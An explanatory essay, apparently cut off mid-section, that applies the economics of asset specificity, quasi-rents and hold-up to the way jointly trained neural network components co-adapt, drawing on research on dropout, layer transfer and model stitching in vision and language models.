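# Co-adaptation of jointly trained neural components as a form of asset specificity

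## What is asset specificity, and how could it apply to parts of a neural network?

In economics, asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves from its current use or partner to the next best one. A tool that stamps one car maker's door panels is highly specific, while a delivery van is hardly specific at all. The term may also apply to neural networks, because engineers usually train a network's parts together, and a part from one network may work badly in another. If a component works only with the parts it was trained with, it is unclear whether one firm could sell it to another as a standard good.

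A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own stored numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer passes on for a given input is called a representation. Nobody decides in advance what its numbers stand for. In a network that labels photographs, some combination of them may track fur or wheels, but which combination depends on how training happened to go.

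Training sets the weights. Engineers run an example through the network, measure the error in the output, calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this over a very large number of examples. In joint training, also called end-to-end training, they adjust all the components at once to reduce one shared error. A component here is any part that someone could in principle supply separately, such as a block of layers, a whole model, or an encoder, which turns raw input like an image into a representation. Engineers can also freeze some components, leaving them unchanged while they train the rest.

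The shared error falls whenever the components work better together, but it does not measure how any of them would perform in a different network. Jointly trained components can therefore become co-adapted, meaning that they work well with each other and worse with replacements.

### Specific and general assets

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize for his work on why some trade takes place between firms and some inside them, contributed most to the economics of asset specificity. In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, Williamson (1988) treats an asset as more specific the less its owner can redeploy it to other uses and users without sacrificing productive value. In the course note *Asset Specificity*, the economist Edward Snyder (2024) measures specificity by the value lost when an asset moves to its next best use. His example is the iPhone's connector plug, which differs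 from the plugs for Android phones. He calls the example trivial, but it is useful because a cheap adapter solves most of the trouble that a wrong plug causes.

How specific an asset is does not depend on how much it cost. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, pointed out that the accounting distinction between fixed and variable costs does not reliably show which investments are specific. A centrally located general-purpose building is a fixed cost, yet its owner can put it to another use. Training workers in one firm's methods may count as a variable cost, yet much of that money is lost if the workers leave. By the same reasoning, a model that was very expensive to train is a general asset if it works equally well for any buyer, while a small, cheap connector that fits only one network is a specific asset.

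An asset can also be specific to an intermediate degree. Williamson's 1988 article describes Thomas Palay's study of the equipment that railways used to carry car parts. The oversized rail cars were specialized to the motor industry, but any car maker could use them. The racks that held the parts in place fitted only one manufacturer's parts. Railways at first owned both, but after problems developed over the racks, ownership of the racks passed mainly to the car makers. A component could likewise be specific to a family of similar networks but not to any one of them, which would have quite different consequences for trade than being specific to a single network.

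Williamson's 1985 book distinguishes four types of specificity, each with its own usual remedy:

- Site specificity arises when successive stages of production stand side by side to save on transport and inventory, and moving either one would cost a great deal. One firm usually ends up owning both.
- Physical specificity lies in the form of the thing, as with a die that shapes one component. Here the buyer can own the die, lend it to whichever supplier makes the best bid, and take it back if the two fall out.
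- Human specificity comes from learning on the job or from working in a settled team. It favours employment over outside contracting.
- Dedicated assets are ordinary production capacity that a supplier adds for one large customer and would not otherwise have built. The parties tend to stay separate and to widen the contract until each has something to lose.

His Nobel lecture, Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, adds brand-name capital and specificity of timing to the list.

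A co-adapted component is most like the die, because its output has a form that only some partners can use. But it acquires that fit more like the experienced worker does, since nobody designs the fit and it grows while the parts work together. Williamson's lecture distinguishes specificity that is evident at the outset from specificity that evolves during a contract, and co-adaptation is the second kind. A data centre that a supplier builds for a single AI laboratory would be a commercially important dedicated asset, but it would not be an example of co-adaptation.

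### Quasi-rent and hold-up

Economists measure the value at stake by the quasi-rent, which is an asset's value in its present use minus its value in its next best use, net of the cost of converting it. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard account, using the example of a printing press.

The owner of the press prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its fixed cost, spread over its life, is $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 less $1,500 less $1,000, or $3,000. The publisher can take only part of this, because a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day for the same press where it stands. The first publisher can push the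 price down to just above $3,500 before the owner does better by switching customers. Klein and his co-authors call the $2,000 difference the appropriable part of the quasi-rent. If there were no second publisher at that site, the first could take the whole $3,000.

Hold-up occurs when one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment that it cannot move. The publisher might plead a depressed newspaper business and ask for a lower rate. The press owner can also allege breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs to get a higher price, because the publisher cannot print tomorrow's paper without a press tonight. Klein and colleagues argue that hold-up affects more than who gets the money. To guard against it, publishers keep standby facilities that they would not otherwise need, firms hold larger inventories, and investors avoid specialised equipment even where it would be the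 most productive choice.

A quasi-rent differs from a monopoly profit in that it can arise even in a market that anyone may enter, once a buyer and seller have committed themselves to each other. Many bidders compete for the original contract, but by the time of renewal the winner and the customer are largely stuck with each other. Williamson calls this shift the fundamental transformation. Similarly, an AI developer might have a dozen encoders to choose from before joint training but, in practice, only one afterwards. Conversely, a model that only one firm can make, but that works for every customer, may earn a monopoly profit with no quasi-rent of this kind.

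In Williamson's theory, asset specificity becomes important only when the future is uncertain, people cannot think of everything, and some of them will take advantage when they can. If the parties could foresee every event, cover it in a contract and enforce that contract at no cost, neither would have leverage over the other. Williamson uses two cost curves to show when a firm should own its supplier. M(k) is the cost of managing a purchase from an outside supplier, and B(k) is the cost of managing the same work in-house, where k is the degree of specificity. At k = 0, B is higher because salaried managers have weaker incentives than independent suppliers and bureaucracy adds its own expense. Both costs may rise with k, but M rises faster because renegotiating with an irreplaceable partner gets steadily harder. Beyond the point where the curves cross, the firm does better to own the supplier.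 Economies of scale favour outside suppliers and move that point to a higher k.

Even then, Williamson's 1988 article treats common ownership as the last resort, after long-term contracts with safeguards. Economists also still dispute the most famous example, General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body.

### The trained component as an asset

The terms carry over to a neural network as follows.

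| In economics | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| The asset | A trained component, such as an encoder |
| The partner | The rest of the network, and whoever controls it |
| Redeployment | Moving the component into another network |
| Cost of conversion | The cost of an adapter, a small trained connector that translates one component's representation into the form another expects |
| Quasi-rent | The component's value in its own network, minus its value in the best alternative network after conversion |

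In a hypothetical example, an encoder is worth 100 in the network it trained with. If its owner moves it unchanged into the best alternative network, it is worth only 20, because the layers there were trained on different inputs and can't use most of its output. The quasi-rent is the difference, 80.

Now suppose that engineers can train an adapter for 3, and that with the adapter the encoder is worth 95 in its new home. After the cost of conversion the move yields 92, and the quasi-rent is 8. With V for the value in the original network, U for the value elsewhere unaltered, A for the value elsewhere with an adapter, and c for the adapter's cost, the general formula is

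quasi-rent = V − max(U, A − c)

In both versions of the example, the encoder falls from 100 to 20 when it is moved without an adapter, so an engineer who tested only that move would report severe dependence. How much the owner stands to lose depends on the price and quality of the repair. Whenever the adapter is worth building, the quasi-rent is the shortfall that remains after adaptation (here 5) plus the adapter's cost (here 3), so an experimenter has to measure both before drawing conclusions about trade. If the adapter cost 40, the quasi-rent would be 45. At 75 or more, the adapter would not be worth building, and the quasi-rent would return to 80.

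The bargaining also depends on what the encoder is worth elsewhere. Suppose the encoder's maker needs a price of 60 to recover the cost of training. If the best outside use is worth 20, the owner of the original network can wait until training is over and then offer 25, and the maker has little choice but to accept. If the best outside use is worth 92 and another buyer will pay close to that, the maker can reject an offer of 25. The network's owner must also consider what the remaining layers would be worth with someone else's encoder. If the encoder is easy to place elsewhere but a substitute for it is hard to find, the hold-up risk falls mostly on the network's owner.

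The comparison is imperfect because the owner of a trained component, unlike the owner of a press, can copy it into a second network without removing it from the first. The owner does not have to choose between partners, so the figures of 80 and 8 describe an exclusive supplier more accurately than one who sells copies. Specificity still puts recovery of the training cost at risk. A single customer has to cover the whole cost if the encoder works in only one network, whereas losing any one customer does not matter very much if the encoder can work in many networks with an adapter for each.

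The analogy is also strained because experiments on networks measure how much the error rises after a component is moved, which doesn't directly give a quasi-rent, a difference in value. A two-point drop in accuracy might make an encoder worthless for reading medical scans, if it put the encoder below the standard that hospitals require, but make no difference to the users of a photo album.

Specificity is also partly a matter of choice. Williamson notes in a footnote to his lecture that designers can usually make a product less specific by redesigning it, with some loss of performance. The adapter reduces specificity after training, with a loss of 5 in the example. Engineers could also reduce it beforehand by fixing a common form for the representation and training every component to use it.

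### Technical integration, ownership and agency

"Integration" has several meanings that are easy to confuse in arguments about AI. Technical integration means that engineers trained the components together as one network. Ownership integration means that one firm controls the components; economists call it vertical integration when the firm owns successive stages of production. Either can exist without the other. A company may own twenty models that were never trained together, and two companies could jointly train a network under contract, with each keeping the rights to its own half.

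Williamson argues in his 1985 book that technology determines who owns what only if one technology is decisively better than all others and permits only one form of organisation. He thinks both conditions are rare. For example, when one factory supplies another, building them side by side saves on transport. The danger of depending on a neighbour that is hard to replace can explain why one firm would own both factories, but the saving in transport cannot, because an independent supplier could also build next door.

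Joint training can be analyzed the same way. During training, the components constantly exchange numbers, passing representations forward through the network and corrections back. Two firms, each holding half of the network, could in principle agree to this exchange. The hard clauses in their contract would cover who may alter the network later, who pays for retraining, and what each firm can do with its half if the other leaves. These are questions about quasi-rents, and most of them would be less pressing if a cheap adapter were available.

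Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz offered a rival explanation of common control in firms that does not rely on asset specificity. Before Alchian joined the work on quasi-rents, they argued that firms arise where nobody can tell how much each person contributed, as when two men lift freight into a truck. Williamson replied that such teams are small (the largest he knew of was a symphony orchestra) and cannot account for big corporations, and Alchian himself later moved to an explanation based on transaction costs. Joint training somewhat resembles the freight example, since the shared error is one number for the whole network and does not by itself show how much each component contributed. This might be a reason to put one party in charge of the training run. It is a weaker reason for one party to own the components afterwards, when a representation passes from one to the next and a seller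 could count and charge for every request.

Neither kind of integration makes a system an agent, meaning a single system that pursues its own goals over time. A network that one firm owns and trained end to end may only transcribe speech, and a system that pursues goals could consist of parts from several suppliers.

The distinction matters for a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or checking a piece of code, and that someone can supply separately from others. *Reframing Superintelligence* treats agents as one class of product that provides services, not as necessary for progress. A single service may well be a jointly trained network whose components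 would fail anywhere else. This doesn't hinder trade in the service as long as its users deal only with the finished output. Co-adaptation becomes an obstacle to such trade when it occurs between services.

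## Why do parts trained together come to depend on each other?

A component can depend on its partners because its outputs follow a convention that no other network shares, or because those outputs are useful only in combination with its partners' outputs. In both cases, moving the component to another network lowers performance. A small adapter can fully correct a mismatch of convention, but it can't always make up for a missing partner.

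### Arbitrary coordinates

Training corrects only the final output, so the signal between layers can take any form that the layers above can use. Suppose the right answer for some input is 3. The lower part of network A passes (3, 5) upward, and its upper part uses the first number. The lower part of network B passes (5, 3), and its upper part uses the second. Both networks answer 3. If an engineer puts B's lower part under A's upper part, the upper part still uses the first number, and the answer is 5. Swapping the two numbers on the way up restores the right answer.

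The general rule is easiest to see in linear layers, which only multiply and add. If the lower layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the upper layer multiplies the result by W₂, the output is W₂W₁x. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, can reverse its effect. If we replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, the output is W₂M⁻¹MW₁x, which still equals W₂W₁x, but the representation in the middle changes from W₁x to MW₁x. In the example M is a swap, but it could also be a rotation or a mixture of the two numbers. Infinitely many networks therefore compute the same function with different internal signals, and which one training finds depends largely on the random weights it started from.

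Real networks apply a fixed nonlinear function between the multiplications, which removes most of the freedom to change coordinates. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates an engineer can make before such a function and still undo after it. The ReLU allows only reordering the numbers and multiplying each by a positive constant. The sigmoid, which maps every number to one between 0 and 1, allows only reordering. The GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, allows at most reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

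Mixing values before a ReLU can make a change that the next layer's matrix cannot undo. The ReLU turns both (3, −5) and (3, −4) into (3, 0). Replacing each pair with its sum and difference first gives (−2, 8) and (−1, 7), which the ReLU turns into (0, 8) and (0, 7). To undo the change, the next layer would have to turn both of these into (3, 0). No matrix can do that, because a matrix that sends (0, 8) to (3, 0) must send (0, 7) to seven-eighths of that, or (2.625, 0).

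Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They inserted either a random change of the permitted kind or a random rotation just before one layer's ReLU. They froze everything up to that point and gave the later layers as much further training as the whole network had originally received. The network lost much less accuracy after a permitted change than after a rotation.

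A change that preserves a network's function can still greatly affect how easily the next user can adapt one of its components, and therefore what that component is worth to them. *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the example of multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant. The network computes exactly the same function, but the training corrections shrink for the first layer and grow for the next. With a large enough constant, further training becomes impossible.

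Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving x + F(x). Reordering the entries of x requires reordering those of F(x) in the same way, because the sum matches entries by position. Godfrey and colleagues show that layers joined by residual connections must therefore share one change of coordinates, whereas an ordinary network could have a different one between each pair of successive layers. Two separately trained residual networks can still end up with different coordinate conventions, but within each network many layers use the same one.

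Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have residual connections and some further symmetries. Their attention heads calculate how much each word should draw on another by multiplying a list of numbers for one word (the query) with a list for the other (the key). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes how a matching change to the keys cancels any invertible change to the queries. Many models also encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers in both lists, a method called RoPE. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that, with RoPE, the only changes that still cancel are a rotation and a positive rescaling within each pair. These changes stay inside a head, so they would cause problems only if someone replaced half of a head, such as its queries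 but not its keys.

Separately trained networks differ in more than their arbitrary coordinates. When Godfrey and colleagues joined such networks through connectors that could only reorder and rescale the units' outputs, the joined networks lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. Connectors that could mix the outputs freely did better still, so the units of one network are evidently not just reordered copies of the units of another. If coordinates were the only source of dependence, asset specificity in neural networks would be a minor matter, because the right adapter would restore a component's full value and the quasi-rent would shrink to the cost of the adapter.

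### Features that are useful only in combination

The current use of "co-adaptation" for neural networks goes back to Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues' *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). A feature detector is a unit in the network that responds to some pattern in the input. It is co-adapted, in their sense, when it is "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors".

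In a network that recognises cats, one unit might respond to both fur and carpet, and another to carpet alone. If a later layer subtracts the second from the first, it gets a good signal for fur. Neither unit is a good fur detector by itself, and a network that received only the first would misclassify carpets as cats. Reordering or rescaling that unit's output wouldn't fix this.

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, not to make components easier to move. Units that have learned to correct each other's mistakes on the training examples may fail together on new ones. Dropout omits each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time the network processes a training example. Because a unit can't rely on the presence of any particular other unit, training favours features that are useful alongside many different combinations of units. After training, all the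 hidden units are used, with their outgoing weights halved because about twice as many are active.

Dropout reduced errors on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, where the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout combined with a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout reduced a single network's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

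These gains do not prove that co-adaptation was the problem. As Hinton and colleagues point out, dropout also works like averaging the predictions of a huge number of different networks, and averaging reduces error whether or not units co-adapt. Their more direct evidence is a set of pictures in which the first-layer features learned with dropout look like simple pen strokes, while those learned without it are hard to interpret. The pictures are suggestive, but they come from a small network and were judged by eye.

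They also compare dropout to a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved, in which sex breaks up sets of co-adapted genes and so favours genes that work well with many others. The comparison is limited for trade in components, because all the units that a unit is combined with under dropout belong to one network and share its coordinates. Dropout may make a unit less dependent on particular neighbours, but it does not train the unit on signals in another network's convention.

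### Retraining half of a network

The standard experiment on dependence between layers is by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves of 500, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. These base networks classified 62.5% of new images correctly.

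They then cut a base network after layer n, for every n from 1 to 7. They kept the layers below the cut, gave the layers above it fresh random weights, and trained again. They ran four versions of this, varying the task and whether the copied layers could change.

| Copied layers come from | Copied layers while retraining | Accuracy compared with the base network |
|---|---|---|
| A network for the same classes | Frozen | Equal for cuts after layers 1 and 2; lower after 3 to 6, most of all after 4 and 5; nearly equal after 7 |
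| A network for the same classes | Free to change | About equal for every cut |
| A network for the other classes | Frozen | Almost equal after layers 1 and 2; slightly lower after 3; clearly lower after 4 to 7 |
| A network for the other classes | Free to change | Higher, by 1.6 percentage points on average |

The loss in the top row is surprising because the task and training images were the same as before, so the copied features must have suited the task. The arbitrary order and scale of the frozen layers' features can't explain the loss either, because the layer just above the cut was trained from scratch and could adjust to them. The discarded upper layers had worked well with these same lower layers, but training failed to find a replacement as good while the lower layers were frozen. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. The layers had reached a solution by training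 together, and the upper ones could not recover it by training alone.

The loss was worst in the middle of the network. Nearly every network trained on photographs learns simple detectors for edges and blobs of colour in its first layer, and almost any later layers can build on those. Near the top, only one or two layers have to relearn, which is apparently easy enough. In the middle, the frozen features are more intricate and there is still a lot to relearn above them.

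Comparing the top row with the third separates two causes of lost accuracy. When the researchers moved layers to the other 500 classes, accuracy fell partly because they had cut the network and partly because the features suited the old classes. Cutting the network also lowers accuracy when the task stays the same, so the rest of the loss comes from task-specific features. Lost co-adaptation accounted for most of the damage at layers 3 to 5, and task-specific features for most of it at layers 6 and 7. When the researchers made the tasks less alike by splitting the classes into man-made and natural things, the drop at the final cut grew from 8% to 25%.

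The two losses mean different things for the comparison with asset specificity. A component that suits only one task has few uses, whoever owns the rest of the network. A component that has lost the partners it co-adapted with could do the same task elsewhere, but only if someone can train good new partners for it.

Freezing by itself seems to do little harm. *SVCCA* (2017) froze the layers of two networks one after another from the bottom up while the layers above kept learning. On CIFAR-10 this saved computation and, if anything, improved accuracy on new images. These upper layers had trained alongside the lower ones before the freeze, whereas Yosinski's started from random weights. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because CIFAR-10 is an easier task than ImageNet, which Yosinski used.

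Layers can also block each other's learning without anyone freezing them. In *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning*, Zilly, Achille and colleagues studied weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training. They found that weights in successive layers can become "mutually frozen", which makes the network less able to adapt to new tasks. In a two-weight network with input x and output a × b × x, the correction to a is proportional to b, and the correction to b is proportional to a. If both weights are close to zero, they barely move, even when the error is large.

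Two details limit how far the 2014 result extends. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs for each cut. Yosinski and colleagues also used dropout only in the sixth and seventh layers, so the middle layers, where dependence was worst, trained without it. It is unknown whether dropout in every layer would have reduced the loss.

### Residual networks and transformers

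The closest thing to a replication in a residual network is *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), by Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. They studied whether two parties could control a model jointly if each held some of its layers. This is close to the subject of asset specificity, because the arrangement protects the parties only if neither can replace the other's share with little training. The researchers therefore trained networks on ImageNet, reset one layer or block, and measured how much training the network needed to recover.

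They compared AlexNet, the design Yosinski had used, with ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. ResNet50 needed a much smaller share of its original training than AlexNet to regain half or even 80% of its original improvement. Both needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully. Retraining only the missing block of ResNet50 worked better than retraining every layer until the network had regained about 90% of its improvement. After that, retraining every layer was faster. This fits Yosinski's finding that frozen neighbouring layers prevent the network from reaching the best solution.

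The 40% figure is an upper limit, since Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining. But they assumed that whoever replaced a component had all of the original training data, which a buyer would often lack. Making every layer of AlexNet 50% larger or smaller had no significant effect on the relative amount of retraining needed for recovery. The size of a component is a poor guide to how specific it is, as is the cost of an asset in Williamson's account.

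Other experiments show looser dependence in residual networks. *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (2017) summarises earlier work showing that removing almost any single layer from a trained ResNet doesn't harm its performance. This is because the residual connection still passes x to the next layer when F(x) is removed, and x is most of that layer's usual input. But *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that layers which survive being reset one at a time generally don't survive being reset together, although up to half can be reset if they are chosen carefully. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet much more sensitive to resets than one trained on CIFAR-10, so looser dependence may partly reflect an easy task.

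Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Yosinski's frozen control on transformers, so the evidence there is indirect. In *No Free Swap*, a single-author preprint, Garcia (2026) copied the weights of one layer over another in GPT-2-Medium, a 24-layer language model, and measured how far its next-word predictions shifted. The shift was small (below 0.10 on the paper's scale) for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, but 2.60 for the first two layers. The middle layers therefore look nearly interchangeable, but they all come from one network and share its coordinates, so the result is little evidence about a layer from a different model.

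Garcia also compared copying one layer over another, which removes the overwritten layer's work, with swapping the two, which keeps both but changes their order. In two Pythia models, the difference between the effects of these operations grew during training. One interpretation is that joint training gives each layer work that the network depends on, while the exact order of neighbouring layers matters less.

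Layers from different models can also fit together if the models started as copies of the same model. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on mathematics in English and another on a second language. They then combined the middle layers of the mathematics copy with the top and bottom layers of the language copy in one model. Averaging the two copies' layers at the joins, to smooth the transition, gave no statistically significant benefit. The researchers attributed this to the brief fine-tuning, which they thought had not moved the representations far apart, and expected that longer training or larger steps would make the averaging necessary.

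## What happens when part of one network is put into another?

Separately trained networks lack the shared starting point that lets fine-tuned copies of one model swap layers. Researchers study their components by stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained connector.

### The procedure and its controls

The version that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) set out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* has five steps:

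1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze every weight in both.
2. Cut both networks at some layer. Keep the lower layers of B and the upper layers of A.
3. Put a connector between them, usually a single matrix that turns B's representation into a list of the length that A's upper layers need.
4. Train the connector, and nothing else, to reduce the error of the combined network.
5. Measure the combined network's error on new examples and subtract the error of the intact network A.

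The result is the stitching penalty. Let r(x) be the representation that B's lower layers produce for an input x, let A_{>ℓ} be everything that A computes after its layer ℓ, let s be a connector from a permitted family S, and let L be the error. Then

stitching penalty = min over s in S of L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

The symbol ∘ means that the output of the step on its right goes into the step on its left. If network A misclassifies 6% of new images and the stitched network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that B's lower layers work with A's upper layers at least as well as A's own lower layers do. The formula refers to the best connector in the family, but an experimenter has only the one that training found, so poor training can make two components look less compatible than they are.

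In image networks the connector usually acts separately at each position in the picture, so it can mix the features at one spot but can't carry information from one part of the picture to another. In transformers, the same matrix acts on each word or image patch. Bansal and colleagues point out that in convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture, an engineer can multiply the connector into the neighbouring layer, so the stitched network doesn't have to be larger than the originals.

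The connector has to be this limited for the result to be informative. Without a connector, B's lower layers would fail even if the two networks differed only in the order of their units. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all of A's upper layers instead can fail to distinguish trained lower layers from random, untrained ones.

Random lower layers also provide a control, because if a trained upper half performs well when stitched to them, the connector itself must be responsible. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses this test to quantify "unwanted learning" by the connector. Bansal and colleagues found high penalties in the control, especially at later cuts. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also ran the control and saw a few high scores close to the input, where a connector can easily undo what one or two random layers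 do to the picture. A low penalty at a very early cut is therefore weak evidence that two trained networks are compatible.

Experiments on large pretrained general-purpose models need another control, because the connector may improve performance simply by adapting the model to the test task. Researchers insert an identical connector at the same layer of one intact model and train it in the same way. Only an improvement over this control counts as a benefit of combining two models.

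### Small image networks

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, when they found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet. In 2021 two groups independently took up the method. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined pairs of convolutional networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. They chose the connector in two ways. In task-loss matching, they trained it to improve the stitched network's final answers. In direct matching, they calculated, without using those answers, the matrix that brought B's representation as close as possible to the one A's own lower layers produced for the same image.

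Task-loss matching nearly reproduced the intact network's accuracy at most cuts in ResNet-20, a small residual network. Even at the worst cut, after the first layer, accuracy was 80% of the intact network's. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

Bansal and colleagues tested five convolutional designs and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, again with different starting weights. Stitching added at most about three percentage points of error, whichever layer they cut at. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. On ImageNet, they stitched the lower layers of self-supervised networks, which had learned from unlabeled images, to the upper layers of a network trained with labels. This added at most about five points of error.

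In the quasi-rent formula, these penalties measure V − A, the value a component loses in a new network even after adaptation. The loss is small for small image networks of the same design.

Sometimes replacing a network's lower layers did not hurt its performance. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network whose own layers had been trained on 10,000, and lower layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, though not the reverse. The owner of the weaker network would have done better with the outside layers than with those trained alongside its upper layers. Bansal and colleagues also used lower layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects. Up to about the middle of the network, these worked as well as layers trained on all ten classes.

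### Why retraining and stitching give different results

The low stitching penalties are consistent with the loss that Yosinski and colleagues found when they trained new upper layers on top of frozen lower ones. Those new layers had to learn from scratch. In stitching, the upper layers have already trained jointly with their own lower layers, so the connector only has to translate between halves of two trained networks.

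Joint training may therefore be important for finding a good pair of halves without tying each half permanently to the other. This means the owner of an encoder can depend heavily on having partners but only weakly on any particular one. A customer who buys the encoder alone and trains everything above it risks the loss that Yosinski found, while a customer who replaces the lower half of a complete network faces the stitching penalty, which is often much smaller.

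The size of the accuracy loss Yosinski found may also be particular to its setting. Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers of a ResNet-18 on only 5,000 images, froze them, and then trained the layers in between on the full set. Although the middle layers had to fit between frozen neighbours, the resulting network came within 2% of the original's accuracy. Its residual connections and easier task may both have helped.

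### Large vision models

Small networks trained on the same ten-class dataset are a favourable case for exchanging parts. Components for sale would more often come from models with different makers, data and purposes. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large image models of this kind. It concentrated on DINOv2, which learned from about 142 million images without captions or labels, and SigLIP2, which learned to match pictures with text. Both have 24 layers.

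The main test was to sort satellite photographs into 62 categories, such as ports and hospitals. With a simple linear classifier on top, the intact DINOv2 scored 46.7% and the intact SigLIP2 scored 53.5%. The researchers then fed the output of DINOv2's lower layers into SigLIP2's upper layers through a small two-layer connector. They trained the connector on the task either from random weights or after a preliminary stage. In that stage, the connector learned either to reproduce SigLIP2's representation at the join or to make the stitched model's final representation match that of the intact SigLIP2.

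| Preliminary training of the connector | Accuracy, joined after layer 2 | After layer 10 | After layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (task only) | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Match the representation at the join | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Match the final representation | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

Much of the apparent severe incompatibility between the two models at layer 2 came from training the connector only on the task. The connector started from random weights, and gradients had to pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach it. Training it to match the representation at the join avoids this problem, but small mismatches there can grow as they pass up through the frozen layers. Training it to match the final representation corrects for this growth directly.

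At layer 2, the stitched model scored slightly below the intact SigLIP2 even with the best method. Replacing the two-layer connector with a plain matrix gave only 26.1% there, so translating between the models' early layers evidently took more than a change of coordinates. With SigLIP2 below and DINOv2 above instead, the plain matrix reached 50.3%, close to the two-layer connector's 53.8%, so how easily a component moves can depend on which model receives it.

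At layer 22 the stitched models scored far above both parents, but most of the gain came from the connector's training on satellite images. In controls with the same connector inserted in just one model, DINOv2 reached 69.9% and SigLIP2 68.9%. The better stitched model, which used SigLIP2 for the lower layers, reached 72.2%. Of the 1,612 test images, it got 163 right that the DINOv2 control got wrong, and 126 wrong that the control got right.

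Connectors trained only to match final representations, without labels, give a cleaner comparison. A model joined this way at layer 18, with DINOv2 below and SigLIP2 above, scored 55.7%, still more than either parent. Stitched models also generally beat the controls on photographs of moths, butterflies and aircraft and at labelling every pixel of a scene, although in a few cases one direction of stitching fell slightly short. Mai and colleagues think the gains, which were modest, come from complementary strengths, with DINOv2 better at visual structure and SigLIP2 at meaning.

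The quality of the lower half limited accuracy. CLIP, an older model, was the weakest of the four. With CLIP's lower layers under SigLIP2's upper layers, joined at layer 22, accuracy was 62.9%, well below the SigLIP2 control. With the halves reversed, it was 71.9%. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak lower half discards information that no upper half can recover. On this evidence, a supplier of good lower layers could serve many buyers, while good upper layers would be worth less to a buyer whose lower layers are poor.

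Mai and colleagues also used stitching to save computation. Some systems that answer questions about pictures run several vision models side by side, which takes several times as much computation as running one. In their *VFM Stitch Tree* (VFM stands for vision foundation model), the models share one set of lower layers and keep separate upper layers, with a connector at each branch. In a system that combined CLIP and DINOv2, running the two models separately took 100% more computation than running one. Sharing 14 layers reduced that increase to 39% and kept an average of 84% of the benefit of the second model. Sharing 22 layers reduced it to about 4% and kept an average of 45%, with a range of 12% to 83% across the five scores.

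### Language models

Joining language models has so far hurt performance more. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They cut the models near the middle or about three-quarters of the way up, and trained matrices to translate between the two models in both directions. They measured the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one).

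| Lower layers from | Upper layers from | Error of the intact model that supplies the upper layers | Error after stitching | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
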